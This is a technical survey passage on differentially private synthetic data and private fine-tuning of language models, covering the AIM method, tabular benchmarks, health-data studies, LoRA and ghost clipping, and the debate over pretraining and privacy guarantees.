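McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022) introduced the Adaptive and Iterative Mechanism (AIM), which chooses marginals one at a time, using its earlier measurements to choose the next. The user supplies a workload, a list of marginals that the synthetic table should preserve, such as those for every combination of three columns.

1. Measure each single column's counts with noise, and fit a first model that treats the columns as independent.
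2. Score every marginal in the workload, and every smaller marginal contained in one of them, by how much measuring it should improve the model.
3. Pick one at random, with a strong preference for high scores. The choice has to be random because the scores depend on the private data.
4. Add Gaussian noise to every cell of the chosen marginal.
5. Refit the model to all the noisy marginals measured so far.
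6. Go back to step 2 until the privacy budget runs out. If the last measurement hardly changed the model, halve the noise for the next one, which uses up more of the budget.
7. Generate rows from the final model.

The score in step 2 is

w · (current error − √(2/π) · σ · number of cells),

where w is larger for marginals that overlap more with the workload. The current error is the total difference between the real counts and the model's counts. The subtracted term is the error that would remain after the measurement, because Gaussian noise has an average size of √(2/π) · σ, or about 0.8σ, per cell. Take a three-column marginal with 4,800 cells in the Adult census data, which has 48,842 rows. With σ = 27, the noise would add up to about 103,000, but two tables of that size can differ by at most 97,684. Measuring the marginal would do more harm than good, however wrong the model is. With σ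 = 5.8, the noise adds up to only about 22,000, so the measurement may be worthwhile. A larger budget therefore lets AIM measure larger marginals as well as measuring each one more accurately.

The model in step 5 is a graphical model, which stores a distribution over many columns as a set of small linked tables. If AIM has measured education with occupation, and occupation with income, the model infers the relation between education and income by assuming that occupation accounts for all of it. The model can become very large if the chosen marginals overlap in complicated ways. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains that MST, AIM and a similar method called PrivMRF avoid this by rejecting marginals that would make the model too complex. In one test at ε = 1, AIM took nine hours with its default limit of 80 megabytes. Raising the limit to 1.28 gigabytes reduced the error by about 13%, but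 the run took seven days.

McKenna and colleagues tested AIM on six datasets with ε between 0.01 and 100. Its error on three-column marginals was on average 8.4 times lower than MST's, but only 1.3 times lower than PrivMRF's. AIM can also estimate its own error from the noisy counts without further privacy loss. In a test at ε = 10, every estimate was at least as large as the true error. The estimates were typically about four times the true error for marginals that AIM had measured and eight times for the others.

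### Why the cost falls quickly

Each person falls into exactly one cell of a marginal, so adding or removing someone changes one count by 1. AIM can therefore add noise to all the cells with the same privacy loss as for a single cell. The amount of noise does not depend on how many people are in the cell.

Suppose the budget covers 30 marginals, all with the same noise, and δ is 10⁻⁵. Each measurement is a Gaussian release without sampling, so the formula from the previous section applies:

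ε = 30/(2σ²) + √(60 · ln(1/δ))/σ.

This gives σ of about 27 at ε = 1 and 5.8 at ε = 5, so the typical error for a cell of 300 people is 9% at ε = 1 and 1.9% at ε = 5. An exact calculation lowers σ to about 20 and 4.9, and AIM also uses about a tenth of its privacy budget to choose marginals.

| People in the cell | Noise relative to the count, ε = 1 | Noise relative to the count, ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|
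| 30 | 90% | 19% |
| 300 | 9% | 1.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.9% | 0.2% |

If a table grows tenfold and the proportions stay the same, the cell of 300 becomes a cell of 3,000 with the same noise. The relative error therefore shrinks roughly as 1/(nε), where n is the number of rows. The scaling is approximate, partly because AIM uses some of a larger privacy budget to measure additional marginals.

Real data also contain sampling error. In a random sample, a count of 300 typically varies by about √300, or 17. The privacy noise is larger than this at ε = 1 but only a third as large at ε = 5. Relative sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, more slowly than relative privacy noise, so in a large enough table the privacy noise hardly matters and a larger ε brings little improvement.

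### The benchmark results

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis*, compared eight methods on five datasets at ε = 0.2, 1 and 5. They trained four kinds of classifier on each synthetic table, tested them on real rows not used to train the generator, and averaged the F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged cases that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases found), and a perfect classifier scores 1. The table gives the results for AIM and TabDDPM, the only one of the eight that used DP-SGD.

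| Dataset | Rows | AIM at ε = 0.2 / 1 / 5 | TabDDPM at ε = 0.2 / 1 / 5 | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSincome | 55,320 | 0.76 / 0.78 / 0.78 | 0.41 / 0.41 / 0.39 | 0.79 |
| ACSemploy | 37,881 | 0.78 / 0.80 / 0.81 | 0.48 / 0.42 / 0.51 | 0.81 |
| Bank | 45,211 | 0.67 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.47 / 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Higgs-small | 98,049 | 0.63 / 0.64 / 0.67 | 0.36 / 0.35 / 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Loan | 134,658 | 0.52 / 0.52 / 0.52 | 0.24 / 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.54 |

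On ACSincome, which comes from US census data, AIM at ε = 0.2 is within 0.03 of real data, and privacy at that ε is strong. However, the δ of 10⁻⁵ is weaker than it should be, since it is above 1/n for Loan. AIM and PrivMRF had the best utility overall. The benchmark is not a fully independent test, because AIM's lead developer, Ryan McKenna, co-wrote it. Other researchers have still relied on such results. For example, *PRISMA* (2026), a method for generating private in-car telemetry, uses AIM because it performed best in a benchmark.

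The 1/(nε) rule explains why AIM improves so little above ε = 1 on the census data, but not why a gap remains on Higgs-small, which has more rows. Higgs-small contains simulated measurements of particles, and some of its columns have tens of thousands of distinct values. AIM needs columns with few distinct values, so Chen and colleagues divided these columns into 100 equal intervals. When they instead used a method that adapts the intervals to the data and produces at most 18 per column, AIM scored 0.67 at ε = 1, matching its score at ε = 5 with equal intervals. Part of the apparent effect of privacy on Higgs-small therefore comes from how the data were prepared. The adaptive intervals also increased AIM's running time from 18 minutes to 690.

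The measured loss in quality also depends on the task. On Loan, AIM's F1 score is within 0.02 of the real data's at every ε. But at ε = 5, its two-column marginals are still about three times as far from the test data's as the real training data's are. A bank could use this synthetic table to train a classifier but should be more careful about publishing statistics from it.

### Generators trained with DP-SGD

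TabDDPM is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic rows in many small steps. Without privacy, it is among the best methods for tables. With DP-SGD, it scores about 0.4 on ACSincome at every ε, and its error on three-column queries is at least 30 times AIM's. Raising ε from 0.2 to 5 does not clearly improve its results on any of the five datasets.

Chen and colleagues found that TabDDPM's training loss did not converge well under DP-SGD. They suspect that tables are the problem, because diffusion models can produce good images under DP-SGD. A table is useful only if its exact values and overall distribution are right, and these are hard to learn from noisy gradients. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

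Dataset size may matter just as much. If every batch contained all 55,320 rows of ACSincome, which is close to the best case for the noise-batch ratio, training for 1,000 steps at ε = 5 would require a σ of about 33. The ratio would then be about 0.0006, roughly 500 times the ratio in VaultGemma's training run. That much noise could explain why even the largest ε in the benchmark did not help.

GEM, another method in the benchmark, also generates rows with a neural network, but it fits the network to noisy marginals instead of training it with DP-SGD. It scored between 0.66 and 0.70 on ACSincome, so using a neural network does not by itself explain TabDDPM's low score. Noisy marginals don't guarantee a useful table, though. PrivSyn, which adjusts its rows to fit one marginal at a time, scored about 0.4 on ACSincome, no better than TabDDPM, although its query errors were close to AIM's. Chen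 and colleagues attribute the low score to PrivSyn's neglect of correlations across the whole table.

The benchmark leaves out private generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network generates rows and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Chen and colleagues excluded them because of their weak results in earlier work, including the 2018 NIST challenge, and McKenna and colleagues had already done so for the same reason.

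Liu, Wang and Cheng (2022), in *On the Utility Recovery Incapability of Neural Net-based Differential Private Tabular Training*, raised ε from 0.1 to 4 in steps of 0.1. Classifiers trained on data from DP-CTGAN, a private GAN, stayed at about 50% accuracy in a two-way test of whether banknotes were genuine, no better than guessing. Those trained on data from PrivBayes, an older method based on marginals, improved steadily. The four datasets had only 150 to 1,372 rows, which put DP-SGD at a severe disadvantage, but PrivBayes recovered utility with the same few rows.

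The trade-off for synthetic tables therefore depends on the method. Methods that use well-chosen noisy counts come close to the utility of real data at a small ε, provided that the table has tens of thousands of rows. Generators trained by DP-SGD had poor utility at every ε tested, though this evidence is thinner because it comes from a single diffusion model and from GANs trained on tiny datasets. Still, AIM's results at a given ε clearly don't predict what DP-SGD will achieve at the same ε, even on the same table.

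These generators also lacked the large amount of similar public data that language models can usually learn from first. Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, point out that public text and images are plentiful but suitable public tables are rare. When Israel released a differentially private synthetic version of its birth registry, the team working on it found only one open dataset of births in the world to prepare with. Hod and colleagues had language models invent substitute tables from column names and permitted values. Pretraining on these substantially improved private classifiers, especially when there were few real records.

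### What marginals miss

A synthetic table can reproduce every marginal that AIM measured and still get other patterns in the data wrong. If the workload includes only marginals of up to three columns, AIM never measures a pattern that involves four. Suppose a drug is dangerous only for older women with two particular conditions. The smaller marginals would partly reflect this, but the model would spread the danger over a wider group of patients.

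Rare categories may disappear before AIM starts. In columns with more than 100 distinct categories, Chen and colleagues merged every category that made up less than 0.2% of the rows, or whose count was less than three times the noise. In Loan, 0.2% is about 270 people. Merging makes little difference to an average F1 score, but analysts can no longer study the merged categories separately.

Small groups that remain after this step are still affected most by the noise. At ε = 1 in the example above, a count of 30 has a typical error of 90%. The effect on fairness is harder to predict. Angelozzi and Arcolezi cite one study in which private synthetic data sometimes increased and sometimes reduced the imbalance between groups, depending on the method. Another study found that marginal-based methods tended to preserve accuracy within groups.

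In their own benchmark, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether standard fairness corrections still work on private synthetic data. They generated tables from four datasets with AIM, at values of ε from 0.05 to 20, and trained three kinds of classifier on them. Privacy alone generally lowered utility and could widen the gaps between groups. On average, the corrections reduced the gap in true-positive rates between two groups by 0.12 and the gap in how often they received a positive prediction by 0.09, but increased the gap in accuracy by 0.02. The most reliable corrections adjusted the predictions of a trained classifier, probably because they don't have to learn from the noisy rows. Angelozzi and Arcolezi first tuned these corrections on real records that the privacy guarantee did not cover, but the ranking was the same when they used private synthetic records instead.

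The generator mattered too. Classifiers trained on MST's synthetic data performed well below those trained on real data, even at large ε, and no fairness correction closed the gap. MST uses the same number of marginals whatever the budget, so a larger ε makes its counts more accurate but doesn't add the relationships it left out. The benchmark compared only two groups at a time, divided by gender or race, for example, and doesn't show what happens to groups of a few dozen people, for whom the noise should be worst.

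### Health data

Medical datasets are often small and have many columns, which is the hardest case for private counts. Winzell, Arvidsson and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking privacy and utility in synthetic tabular cohorts for Alzheimer's disease research*, generated synthetic versions of two research cohorts, training on 1,925 and 3,593 people. They tested DataSynthesizer, which implements PrivBayes, at ε from 5 to 200, and TableDiffusion, a diffusion model trained with DP-SGD, at ε from 1 to 100. Both had low utility. On the larger dataset, TableDiffusion at ε = 100 had the second-lowest utility score of all the methods and settings. Correlations between cognitive tests, which were clear in the real data, became much weaker in the synthetic data.

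DataSynthesizer did much better without DP, so the noise clearly caused its poor results. It used marginals of up to three columns. If each column has 20 values, a three-column marginal has 8,000 cells, several times the number of participants. Most cells are then empty, and even a little noise in each can outweigh the real counts, which is probably why a very large ε did not help. The cause is less clear for TableDiffusion. Two other neural methods, CTGAN and TabPFN, also had limited utility although they used no DP, so a few thousand patients may be too few for such models. Synthpop, a non-private method based on decision trees, produced the most useful data, but that data failed several privacy tests, and no method balanced privacy and utility satisfactorily.

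An ε of 100 or 200 wouldn't have been a meaningful guarantee anyway. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues, 2025) reports that a panel of 13 privacy experts agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure unless it is close to zero, and that private synthetic data need the same tests as any other synthetic data. The review *Anonymization* is somewhat more positive, describing a study in which some recent methods combined good measured privacy with reasonable utility, but only at values of ε that guarantee little in theory.

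For medical research, false discoveries may be more dangerous than a less accurate classifier. Montoya Perez, Movahedi and colleagues (2024), in *Does Differentially Private Synthetic Data Lead to Synthetic Discoveries?*, ran standard statistical tests on private synthetic data, including versions of a prostate cancer dataset with 500 patients and a cardiovascular dataset with 70,000. In many cases, the tests produced far too many false positives, showing differences between groups where none existed, especially at ε ≤ 1.

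In the earlier example, if two groups of 600 patients both have a true recovery rate of 50%, each of the four counts (recovered and not recovered in each group) is about 300. A standard test at the 5% level allows for sampling error but not for privacy noise. With σ = 27, it would wrongly report a difference between the groups about 29% of the time. With σ = 5.8, that rate falls to about 6%, close to the intended 5%. Privacy noise can therefore make a p-value unreliable even when it would hardly affect a classifier.

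Of the five methods that Montoya Perez and colleagues tested, only one kept false discoveries at the intended rate for every ε. It adds 2m/ε to each cell's count, where m is the number of synthetic rows, and draws the rows from the resulting proportions. This makes the proportions more equal, so it mostly hides real differences instead of creating false ones. For 500 synthetic rows, it adds 1,000 to every cell at ε = 1 and 200 at ε = 5. For a cell of 300 patients, the first addition is more than three times the real count and the second is two-thirds of it, which is why the method needed both a large dataset and an ε of at least 5 to detect real differences.

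## Fine-tuning a pretrained model on private text

TabDDPM's poor results would not have surprised researchers working on private deep learning before 2021. The length of DP-SGD's noise grows with the square root of p, the number of trained parameters, while clipping caps the length of each record's gradient regardless of model size. In 2014, Raef Bassily, Adam Smith and Abhradeep Thakurta proved that for convex problems (loosely, those whose loss has a single valley), the worst-case error of private training grows in proportion to √p/(nε), where n is the number of records. Most researchers therefore expected large language models to perform badly when trained privately.

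### Two results from 2021

Two papers from October 2021 overturned this expectation for fine-tuning: *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues) and *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues). Both started from publicly pretrained models and used one training example, such as a sentence with its label, as the privacy unit.

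For classification, both used RoBERTa, a model that learns by filling in missing words. The table gives the accuracy of its 355-million-parameter version on four tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language understanding. The training sets ranged from about 60,000 to almost 400,000 examples.

| Task | Non-private | Yu and colleagues, ε = 6.7 | Li and colleagues, ε = 8 | Li and colleagues, ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
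| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 96.4% | 95.3% | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 90.2% | 87.8% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.7% | 90.8% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 92.2% | 87.4% | 87.5% | 86.4% |

The two groups' privacy guarantees are closer than their reported ε values suggest. Li and colleagues used a Rényi accountant, and a more exact method lowers their ε of 8 to about 7 and their ε of 3 to between 2.4 and 2.8. Reducing ε from 8 to 3 lowered their scores by about one point or less. The gap between private and non-private models is larger, at 1.1 to 4.8 points for Yu and colleagues. On QQP, the error rate rises from 7.8% to 12.6%, so "close to non-private" overstates the results for some tasks.

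The results for text generation were similar. On E2E, a set of about 42,000 restaurant descriptions, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 and measured BLEU, which scores overlap with human-written text from 0 to 100. The model scored 69.5 without privacy, 63.2 at ε = 8 and 61.5 at ε = 3. They also trained DialoGPT, a conversational version of GPT-2, on about 130,000 chat exchanges. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely candidates for each next word, rose from 14.3 without privacy to 16.8 at ε = 8. Human judges rated the replies 3.26 without privacy and 3.09 at ε = 8, a difference within the margin of error.

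Larger models lost less, the opposite of what the dimension argument implies. On MNLI at ε = 6.7, Yu and colleagues found that RoBERTa lost 4.1 points with 125 million parameters and 2.4 points with 355 million. On DART, another task that turns structured data into sentences, GPT-2 lost 5.1 BLEU points with 345 million parameters and 4.3 with 1.5 billion, both at ε = 6.8.

At the time, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 was, to the knowledge of Yu and colleagues, the largest model anyone had trained with DP, and they noted that larger models might behave differently. These results changed how researchers thought about private fine-tuning, and most later work on it builds on the same methods.

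### Why the noise does less harm than its length suggests

When Yu and colleagues privately trained all 125 million parameters of the smaller RoBERTa model, it reached only 53.1% accuracy on MNLI, compared with 83.5% when they trained less than 1% as many parameters. Li and colleagues also trained all of the model's parameters privately and reached about 83%. Yu and colleagues then attributed their low score to poorly chosen settings and low numerical precision. Researchers could easily have mistaken this 30-point loss for an effect of privacy protection.

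Pretraining matters most. At ε = 8, a GPT-2 that started from random parameters scored 24.2 BLEU on E2E, compared with 63.2 for the pretrained one. A comparison with tabular data suggests the same, though it is rough because the tasks differ too. For SST-2, Yu and colleagues used σ = 0.92 and batches of 2,000, a noise-batch ratio of 0.00046. The best-case ratio estimated above for TabDDPM was 0.0006. With nearly the same relative noise over a similar number of steps, the language model lost about one point, while the diffusion model learned almost nothing.

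Batch size is among the most important settings. Developers usually fine-tune with small batches and a low learning rate, but Li and colleagues found that this combination works badly under DP. If the number of steps is fixed, a larger batch requires a larger σ for the same ε, but σ grows more slowly than the batch, so the noise-batch ratio falls. If computation is fixed, a larger batch means fewer steps, and the best results came from large batches with a high learning rate.

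Li and colleagues also got the best results from a clipping norm, C, so small that it shortened almost every gradient. Once every gradient is longer than C, halving C halves both the signal and the noise, and a higher learning rate can make up for the smaller steps. A large C adds noise scaled to a gradient length that rarely occurs.

Accuracy also depended on how the task was worded. Text classification usually adds a randomly initialised layer to the pretrained model, and that layer has to learn from noisy gradients alone. Li and colleagues instead added "It is" and a blank to each film review and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible" in the blank. RoBERTa had already learned to fill in blanks during pretraining. At ε = 3, the change in wording raised the smaller model's accuracy on SST-2 from 86.1% to 91.9%.

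Yu and colleagues relied mainly on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and trains a correction to it:

W + L · R,

where L and R are thin matrices. For a W of 1,024 by 1,024 and a rank of 16, L and R together have 32,768 parameters instead of about a million. All the noise goes into the correction, so it cannot disturb the pretrained weights in most directions. LoRA also saves resources. For the larger RoBERTa, it reduced memory use from 27.9 to 6.1 gigabytes and the time for one pass over SST-2 from 715 to 271 seconds.

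Less noise is probably not the main reason LoRA works, though, because the number of trained parameters is a poor predictor of the score. On E2E at ε = 8, GPT-2 scored 63.2 when Li and colleagues trained all 125 million parameters and 63.4 when they trained only 150,000 through LoRA. Prefix-tuning, which trained about ten million parameters, scored 49.3, and training only the top two layers scored 26.9.

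Xuechen Li and several new co-authors offered an explanation a year later in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?* (Li, Liu et al., 2022). They fine-tuned about seven million parameters of DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, on SST-2 at ε = 8. They recorded the average clipped gradient at each of 2,000 steps, before adding noise, and looked for the directions in which these gradients mostly lay. Then they trained the model again, keeping only the part of each gradient in the top 100 directions but still adding noise in all seven million dimensions. Accuracy was again about 90%, compared with 92% without privacy.

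This answers the comparison of lengths that made the noise look overwhelming. The noise vector in seven million dimensions has a length of about 2,650σC, but the part of it that falls in any 100 directions has a length of only 10σC. The rest does little damage if the loss hardly changes in the other directions. For convex problems, they proved an error bound of the order of

√(k · ln(1/δ))/(nε) + the remainder,

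where k is the number of directions considered and the remainder depends on how much of the gradient lies outside them. If the gradient shrinks fast enough from one direction to the next, the total number of parameters drops out of the bound. Language models are not convex, and the team acknowledged that the experiment does not fully confirm the theorem's condition. The experiment was also a diagnosis rather than a private method, because the 100 directions came from gradients without noise.

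### The memory cost of clipping

DP-SGD has to know the length of every example's gradient before it can clip, and storing all those gradients is expensive. For GPT-2, the gradients of the embedding layer alone take up about 1.5 gigabytes for ten examples. Li and colleagues avoided storing them with a method they called ghost clipping:

1. Run the model backwards once to find the length of each example's gradient.
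2. Multiply each example's loss by C divided by that length, or by 1 if the gradient is shorter than C.
3. Run the model backwards again on the reweighted total, which directly gives the sum of the clipped gradients.
4. Add the noise and update the parameters.

The first step works because the length can be calculated from small pieces. Suppose a layer receives the vector a_t at token t, and g_t is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. The squared length of the layer's gradient is

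Σ (a_s · a_t)(g_s · g_t),

summed over all pairs of tokens s and t. This requires a table with one entry per pair of tokens instead of one entry per weight. The saving is large for short texts but disappears for long ones. At 4,096 tokens, there are 16.8 million pairs, exactly as many as there are weights in the largest linear layers of Llama 3.2 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Meta.

Ullah, Aketi and colleagues (2026), mostly at Meta, dealt with this by estimating the gradient's length instead. In *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping*, they multiply each layer's gradient by a random matrix with only 32 columns and measure the length of the result, without building the full gradient. Memory then grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than its square. In tests on the largest layer, peak memory fell by 39%. The estimate is sometimes too low, which leaves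 a gradient longer than C after clipping. Accounting for this requires slightly more noise. At ε = 0.7, σ rose from 4.07 to 4.35.

### Newer models and more realistic data

Ullah and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama 3.2 1B on texts of 4,096 tokens, with one training example as the privacy unit. The table shows the averages over three runs with randomised clipping.

| Task | Non-private | ε = 9 | ε = 2 |
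|---|---|---|---|
| BBC news, accuracy in sorting by topic | 95.2% | 96.4% | 95.6% |
| BillSum, overlap of summaries with reference texts (ROUGE-1) | 0.493 | 0.486 | 0.480 |
| HotpotQA, exactly correct answers | 61.1% | 61.4% | 61.3% |

The loss at ε = 2 is close to zero on two of the tasks and small on the third. At ε = 0.7, accuracy on the BBC articles fell to 67% with ordinary DP-SGD. Randomised clipping gave 64% or 71%, depending on how it estimated the lengths, but the results varied so much between runs that this difference means little. A model can evidently tolerate noise up to a point and then lose a lot of accuracy abruptly. These scores do not show whether private fine-tuning introduces factual errors.

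JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tested code completion on its own internal code, which is private data, unlike news articles, bills and encyclopedia questions. In *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy*, Grigorenko, Stanojević and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to fine-tune Mellum, a four-billion-parameter model pretrained on public code, at ε ≈ 30. The privacy unit was one training instance of up to 8,192 tokens. On ChrF++, which measures overlap with the correct code, the original model scored 69.3, the private one 74.8 and the non-private one 75.3, so private training kept 92% of the improvement. It kept only 73% on the length of exactly matching passages and 70% on ratings by a language model. Grigorenko and colleagues call the differences between private and non-private training statistically insignificant, but on these last two measures they are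 several times the stated margins of error.

They also report that a membership inference attack became much less successful, with its AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.61, where 0.5 is random guessing. But the private model saw only 80,000 instances before its privacy budget ran out and training stopped, while the non-private model had eight million to learn from. An ε of 30 guarantees practically nothing by itself, and the test can't separate the effect of the noise from that of the shorter training.

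The largest losses come from fine-tuning on email. In *Privacy Enhanced PEFT*, Kunwar, Gupta and two co-authors (2026) fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on the Enron emails, with one record as the privacy unit. They compared full fine-tuning, LoRA, which stores the correction to each weight matrix as two thin matrices, and tensor-train adapters, which store it as a chain of small blocks. The table gives perplexity (lower is better), averaged over eight sizes for each kind of adapter.

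| Method | Trained parameters | Non-private | ε = 5 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 124 million | 14.3 | 24.9 | 28.8 |
| LoRA | 498,000 | 18.8 | 26.4 | 29.3 |
| Tensor train | 66,000 | 20.1 | 25.0 | 27.5 |

At ε = 5, private training raised perplexity by 74% for full fine-tuning, 41% for LoRA and 24% for tensor trains. The increase was smallest for tensor trains partly because they had the highest perplexity without privacy. Still, they had the lowest perplexity of the three at ε = 0.5, so training fewer parameters may help when the noise is strong.

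These losses can't be compared fairly with those on Llama, which look far smaller. Kunwar and Gupta used batches of 32, which is very small for private training. Even with a σ of 0.5, their noise-batch ratio would be over 30 times that of Yu and colleagues on SST-2. Perplexity is also a more sensitive measure. When Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the 345-million-parameter GPT-2 on E2E at ε = 6, perplexity rose by 26% but BLEU fell by only 7%.

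In a separate test, an attacker supplied the starting model and then tried to identify the records used to fine-tune it. The attack's average AUC against LoRA was 95% without DP and between 52% and 58% with DP. Against tensor trains with DP, it stayed near 52%. However, the private models' perplexity in this test hardly changed between ε = 0.5 and ε = 5, so the adapters may have learned very little from the private emails and had little to leak.

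The 95% AUC is a reason not to rely on LoRA alone for privacy. *LoRA Provides Differential Privacy by Design via Random Sketching* (2024) argues that a common form of LoRA is equivalent to training with noisy gradients, and so provides some DP without added noise. When δ is close to zero, DP limits the AUC of a membership inference attack to at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An AUC of 95% therefore means that LoRA's ε in this test was at least 2.9, and it may have been far higher.

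### Learning from rewards

After fine-tuning on examples, developers often train a model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for producing good answers. If the private data are people's preferences between answers, developers can train the reward model with DP. Anything the language model then learns from that reward model is post-processing, which doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee for those preferences. Other developers have added the noise to the language model's own updates, or have trained a generator of synthetic instructions with DP and used only its output.

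The first of these options fails when a program checks the answers, for example against the solutions to confidential exam questions, because there is no reward model to protect. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) studied this case in *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, using one problem together with its reference answer as the privacy unit. The model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely relative to the others. If the developer clipped each answer's gradient separately to norm C, a problem with eight answers could shift the summed gradient by up to 8C. Zhao and colleagues instead combine the gradients of all the answers to a problem before clipping once, so the problem can shift the sum by at most C however many answers the model writes.

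One study trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, using LoRA with differential privacy at ε = 8. The private model kept 85% of the improvement from non-private training on MATH and 90% on GSM8K, both sets of mathematics problems. On CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday reasoning, it kept only 45% and scored 5.8 points below the non-private model.

The high percentages for mathematics are shares of a small gain. Rewards raised accuracy by 2.7 points on MATH and 3.2 on GSM8K, compared with an identical private run in which the rewards had no effect. On MATH, half of that gain disappeared when the scoring also accepted correct answers in the wrong format. Noise at the level required for ε = 1 lowered accuracy on MATH by at most 1.2 points, but there was little gain to lose. The larger loss on CommonsenseQA fits this explanation, since the model had more left to learn there.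 The guarantee is weaker than ε = 8 for someone who contributed several problems, and protecting all of a person's records together requires a different method.

### What the guarantee leaves out

All these results depend on public pretraining, and Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, question whether models trained this way should be called private. Tramèr himself co-wrote the 2021 paper by Li and colleagues, and Kamath co-wrote the one by Yu and colleagues.

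Their main objection is that DP protects only the fine-tuning data. They imagine a company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its users' chat messages at ε = 0.1 and advertises the result as privacy-preserving. A user named Peter W. types the start of a sentence about his phone number, and the model completes it correctly. The company can truthfully reply that its guarantee held, because GPT-2 had memorized the number from a public document during pretraining. The company is invented, but Peter W. is real and GPT-2 can reproduce his phone number. The pretraining data also exposes people who never chose to publish their text. It included a transcript of a private online chat of several thousand messages, which the participants probably did not know anyone had posted.

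Yu and colleagues had already answered part of this in a footnote, arguing that the pretrained models are public, so any harm to the people in the pretraining data has already happened. One could also blame whoever first published the information. Tramèr and colleagues disagree, because a model can spread information much more widely than an obscure web page does. They compare this to doxing, where someone collects scattered personal details and posts them in one place. They also doubt that it would help for companies to explain the guarantee better, because people already struggle to understand DP without having to distinguish two classes of data. They fear that leaks from "private" models will make people distrust DP even where it covers all the data, as in the census.

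The footnote is right about the additional risk, since someone deciding whether to contribute private messages cares about the risk that fine-tuning adds. But it doesn't justify calling the whole model private. A developer could avoid this problem by stating exactly which data the ε covers.

The second objection is that a small loss in performance may only show that the model had already learned the task in pretraining, if the "private" test data resemble the public pretraining data. Tramèr and colleagues give an extreme example from image recognition: OpenAI's CLIP reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10 without seeing any of the CIFAR-10 training images. That is perfect privacy (ε = 0), but it shows nothing about learning from private data. They extend this criticism to the GLUE and GPT-2 experiments, because both the pretraining and the fine-tuning text came from the web. The Llama results are open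 to the same objection.

Some later evidence is reassuring. Tramèr and colleagues themselves cite a study that pretrained on public images, fine-tuned privately on chest X-rays and came close to the best non-private results. It had no model trained privately from scratch for comparison, so we can't tell how much the public images helped. JetBrains' internal code is a better test than web text, and the clear improvement over the original Mellum shows that the model learned something new from private training. But Mellum had already been trained on a great deal of public code in the same programming language, and ε was 30. The Enron emails are less similar to the web pages on which GPT-2 was trained, and the loss there was large, which fits the objection, but the small batches could explain it equally well. Nobody has yet run the decisive comparison, with well-chosen settings, a small ε and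 private text unlike anything in the pretraining data.

Their third point is that the best private results came from models too large to run on a phone or laptop, so users have to send their own text to a company's servers. DP for the training data does not protect that text. This objection has weakened as small models have improved.

Pretraining only on carefully selected text, or on text whose writers agreed to its use, would meet the main objection, but much of the benefit of pretraining has come from the sheer amount of unfiltered data. Another option is to use DP from the first step, but accuracy was much lower with this approach in the image results that Tramèr and colleagues cite. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, the best private model trained from scratch had an accuracy of 39.4% at ε = 8, while one pretrained on four billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1.

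## Language models that write private synthetic tables and text

Pretraining might also improve the DP-SGD generators that did badly on tables. TabDDPM and the private GANs started from random parameters, whereas a pretrained language model has already processed a lot of text about ages, occupations and incomes. Researchers can also compare a language model directly with a marginal method by giving both the same table rows and the same ε.

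### Rows as sentences

To train a language model on a table, developers turn each row into a sentence such as "age is 32, sex is female, income is >50k". The model learns to predict these sentences one token at a time. To generate a new row, developers give the model a beginning such as "income is", and it completes the sentence. A simple program then converts the generated sentences back into a table.

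Language models trained without differential privacy can generate useful synthetic tables. Afonja, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the Adult census data and trained classifiers on the rows it generated (*DP-2Stage*, 2024). The classifiers had an average AUC of 0.907, compared with 0.917 for classifiers trained on real data.

The noise in DP-SGD interferes with learning every token in a sentence, including the column names, the word "is" and the commas, which are the same in every row and contain no personal information. A poorly trained model may produce a value that does not exist, such as "relationship is Ad-serv-spouse". Tran and Xiong (2024), in *Differentially Private Tabular Data Synthesis using Large Language Models*, found that ordinary private fine-tuning on the Adult dataset at ε = 1 failed to produce correctly formatted rows at any point in training. At ε = 8, about 40%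 of rows had the right format after two passes over the data, but this share then fell even though perplexity kept improving.

Perplexity can improve while the format gets worse because perplexity averages over tokens, whereas a single wrong token can make a whole row invalid. If each row has 200 tokens and a model gets each token right 99% of the time, only about 13% of its rows are free of errors.

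Both teams dealt with this by training in two stages:

1. Fine-tune without noise on a table that contains no private records, so that the model learns the format. Tran and Xiong filled this table with random values, using the real column names, categories and numerical ranges. Afonja and colleagues tried the same and also tried unrelated public tables.
2. Fine-tune on the private rows with DP-SGD, giving more weight to the values than to the format. The loss is

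−λ · Σ log p(value tokens) − (1 − λ) · Σ log p(format tokens).

Afonja and colleagues set λ to 0.65. Tran and Xiong found that the share of correctly formatted rows drops sharply at λ = 1, when format plays no part in the second stage.

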